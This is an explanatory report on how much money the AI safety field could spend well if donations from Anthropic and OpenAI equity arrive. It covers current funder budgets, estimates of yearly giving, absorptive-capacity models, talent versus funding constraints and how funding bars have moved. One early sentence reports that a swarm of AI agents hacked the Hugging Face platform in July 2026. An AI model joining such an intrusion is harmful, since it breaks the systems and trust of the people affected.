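# Can the AI Safety Field Absorb a Large Surge of Funding?

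## The field's present budget and the money that may come

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, whether because people misuse them or because they pursue goals their developers never intended. The field began in a handful of small institutes in the 2000s and still relies heavily on philanthropy. Its largest future donors may come from the companies that build the most capable AI models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed on the stock market on 19 November 2026 at a value of about $1.5 trillion, and its founders, many of its employees and the company itself have promised large blocks of shares to charity. Donations from equity in frontier AI companies, or lab-derived money, could multiply the field's budget within a few years. Whether the field can use such sums well depends partly on how much it already spends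 and how much of the new money arrives.

Technical AI safety researchers look for ways to make models behave as their developers intend and to see what happens inside them. Evaluators test what a model can do and whether it behaves dangerously. Policy specialists draft standards and laws and advise governments on them. Training programmes such as BlueDot Impact prepare newcomers for all these jobs. People in the field work at non-profits, university groups, government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, and AI companies.

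After a swarm of AI agents hacked the developer platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood Research, a non-profit laboratory, as one of two outside groups to analyse the breach, according to *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). Redwood had received $36 million in November 2025 from Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, told Smith that this kind of infrastructure would clearly not exist without philanthropy, and that government safety institutes have had trouble keeping their staff. Berger was speaking about his own grantee, but his reasoning is plausible because governments move slowly and few people would want AI companies to be the only ones paying for checks on themselves.

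### What the field spends now

Coefficient Giving was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, which has no staff of its own, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. In an annual letter, Berger put the organisation's 2025 giving across all causes at over $1 billion, including more than $200 million from other donors. Its commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and it expected them to pass $1 billion in 2026, according to its September 2026 post *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*.

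For the field as a whole, the most useful tally is the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people who seek funding or want to give it. Its five largest entries are these:

| Funder | Giving to AI safety in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |
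| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |

Including the smaller funders, the entries add up to about $0.55 billion for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026. Both totals are rough, because some money is counted twice, for instance when Coefficient Giving funds BlueDot Impact, which makes its own grants, and because several entries are guesses from public statements. The Longview figure for 2026 comes from doubling the growth in its published total over half a year. The tally's figure for Coefficient Giving's 2025 spending is also about $50 million higher than the funder's own, probably because the tally defines the field more broadly.

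Some commitments also cover more than one year of spending. Coefficient Giving's include $68 million over three years to Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of AI, and more than $70 million over two years to Redwood. Philanthropists committed roughly half a billion dollars in 2025 and will commit between $1.5 billion and $2 billion in 2026, excluding what governments and AI companies spend on their own teams. Part of this growth is already a response to the wealth that donors expect. Coefficient Giving is scaling up now so that organisations have time to hire and plan before new donors appear.

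The field's workforce is harder to count than its budget. *Safety Research & Resources*, a wiki page, reports about 600 full-time equivalents in technical safety and 500 in governance and policy for 2025, with total growth of about 25% a year. At that rate, the total would be near 1,400 by late 2026. But the count covers only organisations that describe themselves as working on AI safety, so it misses many academics and company researchers who do similar work under other names. The same page cites an estimate from 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that "several thousand people" work on major AI risks.

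The tally of 1,100 has errors in both directions. It includes 10 technical staff at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university group, though a member of the group would have said 18. It also includes 25 at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, although perhaps a quarter of the centre's work concerns risks from transformative AI. The lower figure is therefore best read as the staff of dedicated organisations, who are also the people most likely to depend on grants. The higher figure is closer to the number of people who contribute to the subject in some way.

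### Where the new money would come from

Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) values the pledge at $112 billion at the listing price of $83 a share. In its registration papers, Anthropic describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, with no legal force. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that the founders have not settled recipients, amounts or dates. They cannot sell most of their shares for up to a year after the listing, though they may be able to sell some after about 180 days. The little that outsiders know of their plans does not suggest a particular focus on AI safety. The US Treasury Secretary has said that at least one founder will soon donate to a children's savings programme.

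The employees' money should move earlier. About half of Anthropic's staff have pledged shares, which the company matches three to one for longer-serving employees and one to one for newer staff. Canelakes cites an estimate by the news site TechCrunch that the pledges are worth $23 billion and the matching shares $53 billion, at about $95 a share. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their holdings until spring 2027. The employees have no common plan for the money. In March 2026 Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* named global health charities, safety research and political campaigns as likely recipients, partly because many staff have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations where they do the most good.

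The third source is Anthropic itself, which has placed 846.8 million shares, 5% of the total, in a new Public Benefit Fund. The shares are worth about $70 billion at the listing price. According to Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026), the board may add up to 2% more each time the share price rises 50% and stays there. The board decides what the fund pays out until it adopts a governance structure, and it has announced no timetable.

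This fund may do little for independent safety work. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) mentions large donations to traditional non-profits, direct payments to particular groups of people, and help for workers displaced by AI. Anthropic says its safety and interpretability research stays inside the company because it has commercial as well as public value. The statement does not rule out grants to outside safety groups, but it does not give them as an example either.

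The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, already owns 26% of OpenAI. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) values the stake at $130 billion, which corresponds to a company value of $500 billion. At the $850 billion valuation that observers used in May 2026, the stake is worth about $220 billion. The foundation's causes so far are life sciences, the economic effects of AI, support for communities, and what it calls AI resilience, which covers biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people. It plans to give $1 billion across these causes in 2026. The table above uses an outside estimate of AI safety's share, $250 million.

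Most estimates leave out a possible fifth source of money. Pollard reports that Moskovitz invested early in Anthropic, and that he and Tuna moved the stake into an undisclosed non-profit in 2025. The field's largest existing donors may therefore also hold wealth that comes from an AI lab.

### From assets to yearly spending

*The third wave of American philanthropy* (Ransohoff, 2026) is the best-known attempt to estimate how much money these holdings could provide each year. Nan Ransohoff, head of public goods at the payments company Stripe, published it in May, six months before Anthropic's listing, and described it as napkin math. She started with three pools of assets. The OpenAI Foundation's 26% of $850 billion comes to about $220 billion. For the Anthropic founders, she assumed a joint stake of 13% in a company then worth $900 billion and applied the 80% pledge, which gives about $90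 billion. For the employees, she used an older estimate of $20 billion to $40 billion, made when Anthropic was worth $350 billion. Scaling it with the company's value would have given $51 billion to $103 billion, and she chose $60 billion to be cautious.

The pools total $370 billion. Ransohoff assumed that donors would want to spend 10% of that a year, or $37 billion. She considered that rate conservative, because foundations pay out 5 to 9% of their assets a year on average and donor-advised funds 20 to 25%. (A donor-advised fund, or DAF, is an account in which a donor takes the tax deduction immediately and chooses the recipients later.) For the upper figure, she assumed that both companies would double in value. She also raised the rate to 15%, because donors who worry about the arrival of powerful AI may want to spend quickly. That makes $111 billion, which she rounded down to $100 billion.

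These sums are what donors would like to spend on philanthropy of every kind. Ransohoff expects them to spend less if they cannot find enough projects that appeal to them. To show the scale, she notes that $50 billion a year would pay for 5,000 organisations the size of the Institute for Progress, a think tank with a budget of about $10 million.

The estimate of assets has held up. At the listing price, the founders' pledges are worth $112 billion and the employees' pledges and matches about $66 billion. With $220 billion for the OpenAI Foundation, the total is $398 billion, excluding the Public Benefit Fund, which did not exist in May. The new valuation of the founders' pledge implies a joint stake of about 9%, well below Ransohoff's 13%, but the rise in Anthropic's value made up the difference. All these amounts change with share prices. A fall from about $95 to $87.64 within the first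 three trading days reduced the employees' and the company's part alone by $12 billion.

Critics disagree with her about the yearly rate. Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford who studies philanthropy, debated the estimate with Berger in July, and the exchange appears in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*. Berger said that these donors may well move faster than their predecessors and that 10% is "not a crazy assumption", though he thought the range of outcomes was much wider than any single number suggests. Reich pointed out that in earlier waves of new wealth, the rich gave away only about 1 to 1.5% a year, even after very public campaigns for giving. But he said this wave might differ, because people who expect AI to transform the world within ten years have a reason to spend before it does, if they act on that belief. Berger replied that slow giving was a real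 risk but not one of his central worries.

Some of the gap arises because the two rates seem to have different bases. Reich's figure describes what rich people give out of their fortunes, whereas Ransohoff's 10% applies to money that already has a charitable purpose. The founders are nearer to Reich's case because they still own their shares, but the OpenAI Foundation's stake already belongs to a charity. Berger suspects that the foundation will eventually become a private foundation under US tax law, which would oblige it to pay out 5% a year. On its $220 billion stake, that would be $11 billion, more than twice what a 1.2% rate would produce from the entire $400 billion. The foundation plans to give $1 billion this year, which is less than 0.5% of its stake and a lower rate than that of Reich's historical donors, but this may only reflect a first year of operation.

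The dispute over the employees' giving is mainly about donor-advised funds (DAFs). Reich calls them a scandal. The law sets no minimum payout, the firms that manage the accounts earn fees for as long as the money stays, and wealth advisers are recommending them to Anthropic staff who have no giving strategy yet. Berger replied that DAFs pay out about 20% a year on average, far more than private foundations. Reich accepted 15 to 20% as the industry-wide figure but objected that nobody publishes figures for individual funds. This is a good objection, because the average would be 20% even if a fifth of all accounts paid out everything each year and the rest paid nothing. Adam Nash, who runs the DAF provider Daffy, told Pollard that people who work in AI are already giving, but he has a commercial interest in promoting DAFs. The employees' record after spring 2027 will be better evidence than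 these averages.

### How much could reach AI safety

Only part of any yearly flow would go to AI safety, and no donor has announced a fixed share. Coefficient Giving will devote about half of its 2026 total to the field, and the OpenAI Foundation perhaps a quarter. Individual donors will probably spread their gifts more widely, and Berger expects well under half of them to defer to organisations like his. Some safety groups would also turn part of the money away: METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told Transformer that it takes nothing from AI companies or their executives. Shares of 5% and 20% are therefore reasonable test values, though the upper one could prove too low. Applied to $400 billion of assets, with one spending rate from Reich's range and one from Ransohoff, they give the following yearly sums:

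| Yearly spending on all causes | 5% to AI safety | 20% to AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2% of assets ($4.8 billion) | $0.24 billion | $0.96 billion |
| 10% of assets ($40 billion) | $2 billion | $8 billion |

The highest figure is more than thirty times the lowest, and the spending rate accounts for more of that spread than the share does. Coefficient Giving expects to commit roughly $1 billion to AI work in 2026, mostly from Good Ventures, so $8 billion a year would be like adding eight more funders of that size. Either of the middle values would add between half and slightly more than all of this year's philanthropic total for the whole field. At the bottom of the range, the new donors together would give less in a year than the $352 million that Coefficient Giving committed in August 2026 alone.

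## What absorptive capacity means, and what makes a constraint binding

The AI safety field could spend even $8 billion a year by paying everyone more, so the useful question is how much it could spend well. Absorptive capacity is the amount of money per year that a field can turn into work that meets the funding bar, the lowest expected value per dollar at which a funder still makes a grant. The bar applies to the marginal return, the value of the last dollar spent, because a good average can hide many useless grants.

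Whether the field can spend $5 billion depends on the minimum return a funder will accept and the period over which the money is spent. A funder content with half of today's marginal return may find $5 billion of acceptable projects where a stricter one finds $2 billion. The period matters as much, because spending $5 billion in 2027 would require people who already know the work, while a budget of $5 billion a year from 2032 could employ people who are now students.

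Economists who study foreign aid use the term in almost the same sense, and have applied it to the same sum. In 2003 the US government planned to give $5 billion a year to some 20 poor countries through a new programme, the Millennium Challenge Account. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Clemens and Radelet (2003) asked whether those countries could use it. They defined a country's absorptive capacity as the point where the marginal return on aid falls to a minimum acceptable level. They distinguished this from the "saturation point", where another dollar of aid adds nothing.

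The gap between the two can be large. Most of the studies Clemens and Radelet reviewed modeled aid's effect on economic growth as bA − cA², where A is aid as a percentage of GDP. One more percentage point of aid then adds about b − 2cA, which falls to zero at the saturation point, A = b/2c. With one study's estimates, b = 0.314 and c = 0.008, saturation comes at 19.6% of GDP. A donor who insists on at least half the return of the first dollar would have to stop at 9.8%. Clemens and Radelet treated the estimates as rough, and they had picked only studies that found a benefit from aid. Most of these put saturation between 15 and 45% of GDP.

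How donors divide the money also matters. If donors had divided the $5 billion in the same proportions as existing aid, total aid would have risen to 52% of national income in Nicaragua but 0.6% in India. Likewise, a surge of AI safety money would reach the limit of what its recipients can absorb much sooner if it went to the ten best-known groups than if it were spread across the field.

### What the term does not mean

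Charity evaluators use "room for more funding" to mean the additional money that one organisation could spend well. Adding up these amounts does not give the field's capacity, because two laboratories hoping to hire the same research director would both count the salary, but only one would spend it.

Whether a group has room for more funding also depends on which funder's standard applies. In May 2026 Coefficient Giving advertised for grantmakers, the people who investigate and recommend grants, in a post titled *ai safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. A commenter named five groups, METR among them, that could each absorb another $10 million and do some good with it. The post's author replied that a group may be able to put more money to good use and still fall below Coefficient Giving's required return. It may also want other funders so that it stays independent, or be waiting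 for a review that nobody has time to do. An unfilled budget is therefore weak evidence of unused capacity.

Being able to disburse money is a much lower hurdle. In July 2026 the Center for Global Development, the think tank where Clemens had worked, published a post on the AI windfall. *We Can Spend $50 Billion a Year Effectively* points out that the US government disbursed about $50 billion in foreign aid in 2025, and that regular cash payments to everyone in extreme poverty would take roughly $500 billion a year. But the new donors want programmes with good evidence and high value per dollar, and according to the post, there are too few intermediaries who can pick them. The post's sample budget of $50 billion also includes several one-off and multi-year items, so it does not show that donors could spend that much every year. Still, development donors can fund cash transfers, a standard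 product of known value, in almost any quantity, while AI safety has no comparable grant.

Management research uses the term differently, following Cohen and Levinthal's *Absorptive Capacity* (1990), which defines it as a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, assimilate it and put it to commercial use. Here a firm absorbs knowledge rather than money, and is limited by how much related knowledge its staff already have. The paper cites an experiment in which students who knew the programming language Pascal learned LISP much more effectively than beginners did. Firms build this capacity partly as a by-product of their own research, and a firm that neglects an area early may never catch up. The idea has some bearing on funding too, because a funder who has followed a subject for years can recognise a good proposal in it, while a new donor needs time to develop that familiarity.

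### A simple model of money and people

Economists describe how inputs combine into output with a production function. Sempere (2020), in *Labor, Capital, and the Optimal Growth of Social Movements*, a draft, applied this kind of reasoning to movements such as effective altruism. 80,000 Hours' *The growth of effective altruism* likewise treats the movement's impact as a function of its people and its funding. The simplest version for AI safety is

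Q = M^a × T^(1−a)

where Q is the field's output, M its money and T its stock of experienced people. The exponent a says how strongly output responds to money: 1% more money raises output by about a%. Nobody has measured it for this field. With an assumed value of 0.3, the effects of a surge are as follows.

| Money | Experienced people | Output | Value of the last dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| × 10 | unchanged | × 2.0 | × 0.20 |
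| × 10 | × 3 | × 4.3 | × 0.43 |
| × 10 | × 10 | × 10 | unchanged |
| unchanged | × 3 | × 2.2 | × 2.2 |

Ten times the money with the same people doubles output. The nine additional budgets together add only as much output as the original one produced, so each added dollar produces, on average, a ninth as much as each original dollar. Tripling the people with no new money slightly more than doubles output. These results depend heavily on the exponent a. If a were 0.5, ten times the money would triple output, and if it were 0.1, output would rise by only a quarter.

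The model also gives a formula for absorptive capacity. The last dollar produces a × (T/M)^(1−a). Setting this equal to the funding bar b and solving for M gives

M = T × (a/b)^(1/(1−a))

Capacity at a fixed bar is proportional to the number of experienced people. Halving the bar lets a funder spend 2.7 times as much with the same number of people.

To illustrate with a $5 billion budget, suppose that this year's philanthropic total of about $1.8 billion just meets the present bar. The larger budget is 2.8 times that. With the same people, its last dollar would be worth about half as much as the last dollar is now. To keep the bar where it is, the number of experienced people would have to grow to 2.8 times its current size, which would take about four and a half years at the 25% annual growth rate from one count of the field's whole staff. The number of experienced people may well grow more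 slowly, because newcomers need time to gain experience.

These figures are only as reliable as the formula, which tends to overstate the effect of extra money because it assumes that money can always replace people to some degree, for instance by buying them computing power or assistants. If every project needed people and money in a fixed ratio, money beyond that ratio would add nothing. AI systems that could do researchers' work would make extra money more useful, since it could then buy something close to T.

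The formula also ignores delays and friction. It implies that a field with ten times the money and people does ten times as much, although larger fields duplicate work and spend more time on co-ordination. Donors cause some of that friction themselves. Clemens and Radelet report that some poor countries received more than a thousand visits from aid missions in a year, each of which took up the time of the most capable officials. A laboratory director with a dozen funders has the same problem on a smaller scale.

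Its most important omission is that spending can create capacity. Clemens and Radelet note that aid can build refrigerated warehouses for medicines where a country has too few, and can train health specialists, though that takes longer. Berger told Asterisk that Coefficient Giving is scaling up early partly for this reason. In the model, moving a fifth of a field's budget from research to training reduces output by only 6 or 7%, and a 10% rise in the number of experienced people is enough to make up the loss. The actual loss would be larger, because experienced people have to do the training and cannot do research in those hours.

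### When a constraint is binding

The binding constraint is the input whose increase would currently raise the field's output most. Comparing money with people requires a common unit, and 80,000 Hours' *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015) proposed the salary. By this definition, a cause is constrained by a type of talent if one more paid worker of that type would create much more progress than a donation equal to the worker's salary. If the donation would create more progress, the cause is funding-constrained.

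In the model above, one more experienced person adds as much as extra funding equal to 2.3 times the field's budget per experienced person. If the field spends three salaries for each experienced person it has, that is about seven times the new person's salary. If the budget then grows tenfold and the number of experienced people stays the same, that multiple rises to about 70. So a funding surge makes a field more talent-constrained even if nobody leaves and hiring gets no harder.

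A field with plenty of money can still fail to hire the people it needs, partly because pay rises are expensive. 80,000 Hours' *Think twice before talking about ‘talent gaps’*, which corrects the organisation's earlier advice, gives the example of a group of ten equally paid staff that raises salaries by 10% to attract an eleventh. If fairness requires the same rise for everyone, hiring the eleventh person costs about twice the old salary. Other people could not be hired this year at any salary, because they would need several years of training before they could do the job.

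The correction also replaces "talent" with specific skills. For AI, it lists several, including machine-learning researchers able to do field-defining work, people who can run a small non-profit, and policy experts who could work in influential government positions. A surplus of one kind doesn't relieve a shortage of another, so complaints about a lack of money and complaints about a lack of people can both be true. Suppose a group has money for three junior researchers, eight good applicants, and one supervisor who can guide five. It needs more money to hire a fourth and fifth researcher. Once it has hired them, it needs another supervisor, and three good applicants still have no job. A rejected applicant will report that the field lacks funding, while the group's director will report that it lacks people.

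Several organisations in 80,000 Hours' 2018 survey reported being short of neither money nor talent. They were probably limited instead by management capacity, the difficulty of co-ordination or uncertainty about what to do next. 80,000 Hours and others have also used another definition, which counts an organisation as talent-constrained if a suitable candidate would help it more by taking the job than by earning money elsewhere and donating it. This definition is flawed because the result depends on the kind of person the organisation needs. An organisation that needs a community organiser would look more constrained than one that needs a chief operating officer, simply because community organisers earn less elsewhere.

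### How the verdict has moved

80,000 Hours argued in 2015 that AI safety was short of people. Elon Musk had given $10 million for safety research through the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had added only $1 million, because it judged that this would cover the remaining high-quality proposals. Other wealthy donors wanted to fund researchers but could not find enough. 80,000 Hours expected the shortage to worsen, since Open Philanthropy planned to spend far more and nothing comparable was increasing the number of people. As a careers organisation, 80,000 Hours has an interest in this conclusion, but the money that donors left unspent supports it.

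The number of people then began to catch up with the money, until rising asset prices and a new donor, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, put money ahead again. 80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing?* (2021) estimated that donors had committed about $46 billion to effective altruist causes of all kinds and were giving away about $420 million a year, or roughly 1%. This low rate does not by itself show a shortage of people, since donors may also hold money back in the hope of better opportunities later. Part of the $46 billion also disappeared when FTX collapsed.

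FTX collapsed in November 2022. By July 2023, money had become the limit on alignment grantmaking, according to *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now*, a post by a grant recipient passing on what grantmakers said in conversation. Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. One new grant round had received far more promising applications than it could pay for, and the Long-Term Future Fund, which mostly supports individuals and small projects, had run short of money. One commenter thought that FTX's money had drawn many people into the field, and that they then looked for grants elsewhere.

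In the comments on the same post, one participant reported the opposite complaint, that staff at Open Philanthropy had said they lacked the qualified grantmakers to hand out money fast enough. Another participant's figures for 2022 help reconcile the two accounts. Open Philanthropy made 53 AI safety grants that averaged $1.3 million, and the Long-Term Future Fund made 135 that averaged $38,000. A small project needs nearly as much investigation as a large one, so a funder with much money and few staff will favour large grants, and the individuals who depend on small ones will run out of money first. But a lack of staff was not the whole explanation, because Open Philanthropy had also raised its bar after the collapse and given the loss of money as its reason.

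The shortage at the Long-Term Future Fund turned out to be small in absolute terms. Linch (2023), who worked on the appeal, reported in September that donors had given about $1.1 million and that matching by Open Philanthropy had brought the total to $3.3 million. That was enough to keep the fund from being very short of money for about six months, though it could still have made good use of more. Open Philanthropy had spent more than twenty times that total on AI safety in 2022.

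Coefficient Giving's May 2026 post again identifies people as the main constraint, saying that most of the money donors hope to give has yet to be given because very few advisers can find and check opportunities. The post is a job advertisement, so it can be expected to stress the job's importance. But the organisation had extended its deadline for lack of applications while its budget for AI work was growing fast, which is hard to explain as a shortage of money.

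The earlier observers may have been right despite these reversals. Money can double or disappear within months, while experienced people accumulate over years, so which of the two is scarcer changes with the amount of money available. Choosing a career based on the latest assessment is therefore risky, because the shortage may end before the training does.

### Missing people and missing ideas

A field can have enough money and people and still make little progress if it lacks new ideas about how to solve the problem. 80,000 Hours lists these "insights" as a separate bottleneck. In the production function, ideas would multiply the other two inputs, so when the multiplier is close to zero, adding money or people doesn't help much.

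A field could have a thousand able researchers and the money to pay them, but no agreed problem for them to work on. Each would spend the first year choosing a question, and at the end they could not tell whose answer counted as progress. Hiring a hundred more like them would add another hundred questions, while one well-posed problem with a test for success would give many of the thousand something to work on immediately. By the test of the additional unit, this field lacks ideas, not people, even if its directors complain that they cannot find anyone good enough to hire.

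Ideas come from people, so a shortage of ideas is partly a shortage of a rare type of person. 80,000 Hours counted the ability to bring order to a field without settled methods among the skills that AI work needed. But while a funder can recruit an operations manager or a machine-learning engineer by looking at what candidates have done, nobody can identify in advance who will find the right problem, and offering a larger salary does not make that person easier to recognise.

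Participants in the 2023 discussion of *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* disagreed about how much this matters when budgets are very large. One asked why spending $100 billion a year on alignment should produce less progress than a small group of enthusiasts, given that cancer research, despite its waste, achieves far more than 300 perfectly co-ordinated people could. Another replied that clinical trials eventually show which cancer treatments work, but alignment has no comparable signal, so a surge of money could fill the field with people who judge one another's work by standards unrelated to whether it helps. The first participant agreed that more funding would stop helping at some point, but said that a field with fewer researchers than linguistics had not reached it.

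The reply about clinical trials identifies the right variable, but it applies to only part of AI safety. Coefficient Giving's post says that dozens of new projects need founders, including a credible scorecard for AI companies and technology to verify international agreements. The ideas for these projects already exist. The hard case fits better where researchers disagree about what a solution would look like, as they do for systems that may become more capable than the people who check them. In 2015, 80,000 Hours reported that some funders were holding back because they doubted that safety research could make progress at all, and that earlier demonstrations of progress had brought large increases in funding. A convincing result mattered more to those funders than another qualified applicant.

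## The funding bar and diminishing returns

How much money the field can absorb depends on the funding bar, which funders choose. In theory, a funder estimates how much good each proposal would do per dollar and funds them from highest to lowest. It stops when the next grant would do less good than the same money saved for a later year. The bar is the good per dollar it expects from the last grant it makes.

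The comparison with saving is hard because the funder has to guess what it will find years from now. In *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later (2016 Update)*, Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky tried to estimate the value of the "last dollar" Good Ventures would ever give, relative to a gift to the best global health charities (Karnofsky 2016). He imagined four discoveries that could each make the last dollar five times as valuable as such a gift, for instance that work on AI risk could absorb billions. If each has an independent 10% chance, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. Saved money is then worth at least 5 × 0.34 = 1.7 times as much as a gift to those charities today, even if it does no good otherwise. Karnofsky called his view tentative and unstable, and found it of little use for deciding on particular grants.

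Some funders estimate the value of their grants numerically. GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, publishes its bar, most recently eight times its benchmark. Coefficient Giving's *How We Use Back-of-the-Envelope Calculations in Our Grantmaking* (2025) describes rough models that compare a grant's expected benefits with its costs. But grants meant to protect the long-run future are harder to value, and Karnofsky had seen no calculation for them that he trusted over informal judgment.

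Karnofsky (2023), in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*, explains how Open Philanthropy replaced the pause with a funding bar for its "longtermist" grants, which covered AI safety, biosecurity and the growth of effective altruism. Staff ranked nearly all such grants from the previous 18 months by asking which of any two they would make if they could make only one. They split some grants into parts, because the first million dollars for a project might rank far above the next. They then divided the list into tiers, calculated the cost of funding everything down to each tier, and compared these totals with a yearly budget they could sustain. They decided to fund tier 4 and better, plus tier 5 under conditions such as a short investigation.

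The sustainable budget depended on how long the money had to last. If investments earn 5% a year after inflation, a foundation that spends about 8% of its initial capital each year will run out in 20 years, and one that spends 5.5% will run out in 50. Open Philanthropy chose to spend at roughly half the 20-year rate. The bar therefore depended on its spending plan. At the same return, a foundation that wanted to use up its money in five years could spend 23% a year, nearly three times the 20-year rate, and would go much further down the same list.

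### What a larger budget does to the bar

How far the bar falls depends on how quickly funding opportunities get worse as spending grows. In the production function above, increasing funding tenfold with the same number of people cuts the value of the last dollar to about a fifth of what it was.

Philanthropists often assume logarithmic returns instead. Output is then Q = k × ln M, where M is the budget and k is a constant, so every doubling of the budget adds the same amount of output. The last dollar produces k/M, which falls to a tenth when the budget grows tenfold.

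Both follow a more general rule that the value of the last dollar is proportional to M^(−η). The exponent η is 1 − a, or 0.7, in the production function and 1 under logarithmic returns. Open Philanthropy once estimated η at about 0.375 for GiveWell's top charities, where returns fall slowly because a malaria programme can move on to the next region. The value of the last dollar, as a share of its current value, changes as follows.

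| Change | η = 0.375 | η = 0.7 | η = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget × 3 | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| Budget × 10 | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Budget × 10, opportunities × 3 | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.30 |

The bottom row assumes that the field finds three times as many projects at every level of quality. If opportunities grew as fast as funding, the bar would not fall. Opportunities can grow quickly when the technology changes. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), better AI models made experimental safety research more tractable in early 2025, and a lack of useful research directions stopped being the main obstacle. The funder's technical safety grants then rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025.

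A ranked list also leaves out projects that nobody has proposed yet. Alexander Berger wrote in the same letter that many of Coefficient Giving's best grants were far above its bar, but staff first had to recruit a founder or help build the organisation. *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving*, by one of the funder's grantmakers, similarly objects to the idea that the job consists of sorting a pile of proposals. The curves above are therefore a better description of a funder that waits for applications than of one that creates projects.

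### Three ways to lower a bar

When people say a funder has lowered its bar, they may mean that it accepts less valuable projects, accepts less certainty about them, or investigates them less. Here, the phrase has only the first meaning.

Accepting less certainty need not reduce expected value. A project with a 10% chance of producing 20 units of good per dollar is worth as much in expectation as one that will certainly produce two. In 2019, Coefficient Giving made its first grant to what became MATS, a research training programme, giving $250,000 to a side project of some Stanford students. The first cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. MATS now trains around 100 people per cohort. One success is little evidence of how often such bets succeed, but it shows why a funder might want to make many of them. However, uncertain estimates also contain larger errors, so the highest-ranked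 proposals will include some that staff have overrated.

Investigating proposals less thoroughly saves time but leads to more mistakes. Suppose a grantmaker can study ten proposals a year thoroughly or thirty quickly, and each project would cost $1 million. Half the projects would produce $2 million of benefit each, and the rest would produce nothing. With thorough study, the grantmaker funds all five good projects among the ten, which produce $10 million of benefit. If quick study misjudges a fifth of proposals, the grantmaker funds twelve good projects and three worthless ones, which together produce $24 million. The ten extra grants cost $10 million and add $14 million of benefit, so they are worth making if the funding bar is below $1.40 of benefit per dollar, even though the average return falls from $2 to $1.60 per dollar.

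That result changes if bad projects do harm. If each bad project caused $2 million of damage, the ten extra grants would add only $8 million, less than they cost. A quick investigation is therefore more suitable for a modest research stipend than for a campaign that could discredit other groups.

Grantmakers have started to investigate grants more quickly. In the comments on *ai safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, one reader asked why Coefficient Giving did not relax its rigour instead of hiring more staff. Julian Hazell, whom the funder had hired as a grantmaker, replied in June 2026 that AI safety funders were already requiring less rigorous investigations than a year before, though he stressed that this was only his impression. In September, Coefficient Giving confirmed that it had shortened its investigations and that a typical grant now needed active approval from only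 one person besides the main investigator. It approved $10 million for an institute led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after the first conversation.

### How bars have moved since 2022

In March 2022, when money was plentiful, the Open Philanthropy team working to grow the longtermist community reported spending less time on evaluation, because most of what it wanted to fund would probably clear the bar anyway. Eight months later FTX collapsed. Open Philanthropy announced that it would have to raise its bar, since it would now be choosing among many projects that FTX's foundation had supported. The fall in Meta's share price had also shrunk Open Philanthropy's resources, and it paused most new longtermist commitments.

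In the ranking exercise, about 40% of the longtermist grants of the previous 18 months, by value, would have passed the new bar outright, and about 70% would have passed if the whole conditional tier had qualified. Karnofsky gave 55% as a reasonable single estimate. He did not think the other 45% had been bad grants. He expected total longtermist spending to stay level or rise despite the higher bar, because so many good projects had lost their funding.

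The Long-Term Future Fund has published more detail. Its managers score applications from −5 to +5 and fund those whose average exceeds a threshold. The threshold was 2.0 until November 2022, then 2.5 until July 2023, and 2.9 by August 2023. That month the Long-Term Future Fund described invented grants, blended from real applications, that it might add at different six-month budgets. These are some of them:

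| Six-month budget | A grant the fund might add |
|---|---|
| $1 million | $120,000 for a researcher with a machine-learning PhD to develop a new way to interpret models |
| $5 million | $15,000 to translate a series of blog posts into Spanish |
| $7.5 million | $85,000 for a computer scientist whose earlier grant had brought no substantial results to try another research area |
| $10 million | $2,000 for a student to present a paper that the managers do not consider particularly important |

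The examples illustrate diminishing returns but cannot show how steep the decline is. Managers score applications precisely only near the threshold, so the scores don't measure how much better the best grants are than the worst. The budgets do show that the fund was receiving more and better applications than when its threshold was 2.0. Funding everything above that old threshold would have cost about $7.5 million over six months, more than the fund had ever spent in six months while using it.

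In November 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund described the most promising applications it had turned down for lack of money. That year, it also said that a common borderline applicant was a student or recent graduate with above-average but unexceptional achievements. In 2024, it listed grants that it had narrowly accepted or rejected, from $6,000 for a weekend research project to $175,000 for three years of doctoral work. Several of these applicants had published in leading machine-learning venues. Applicants near the bar therefore seem to have become stronger, although the fund rewrote the details each time and selected the examples differently.

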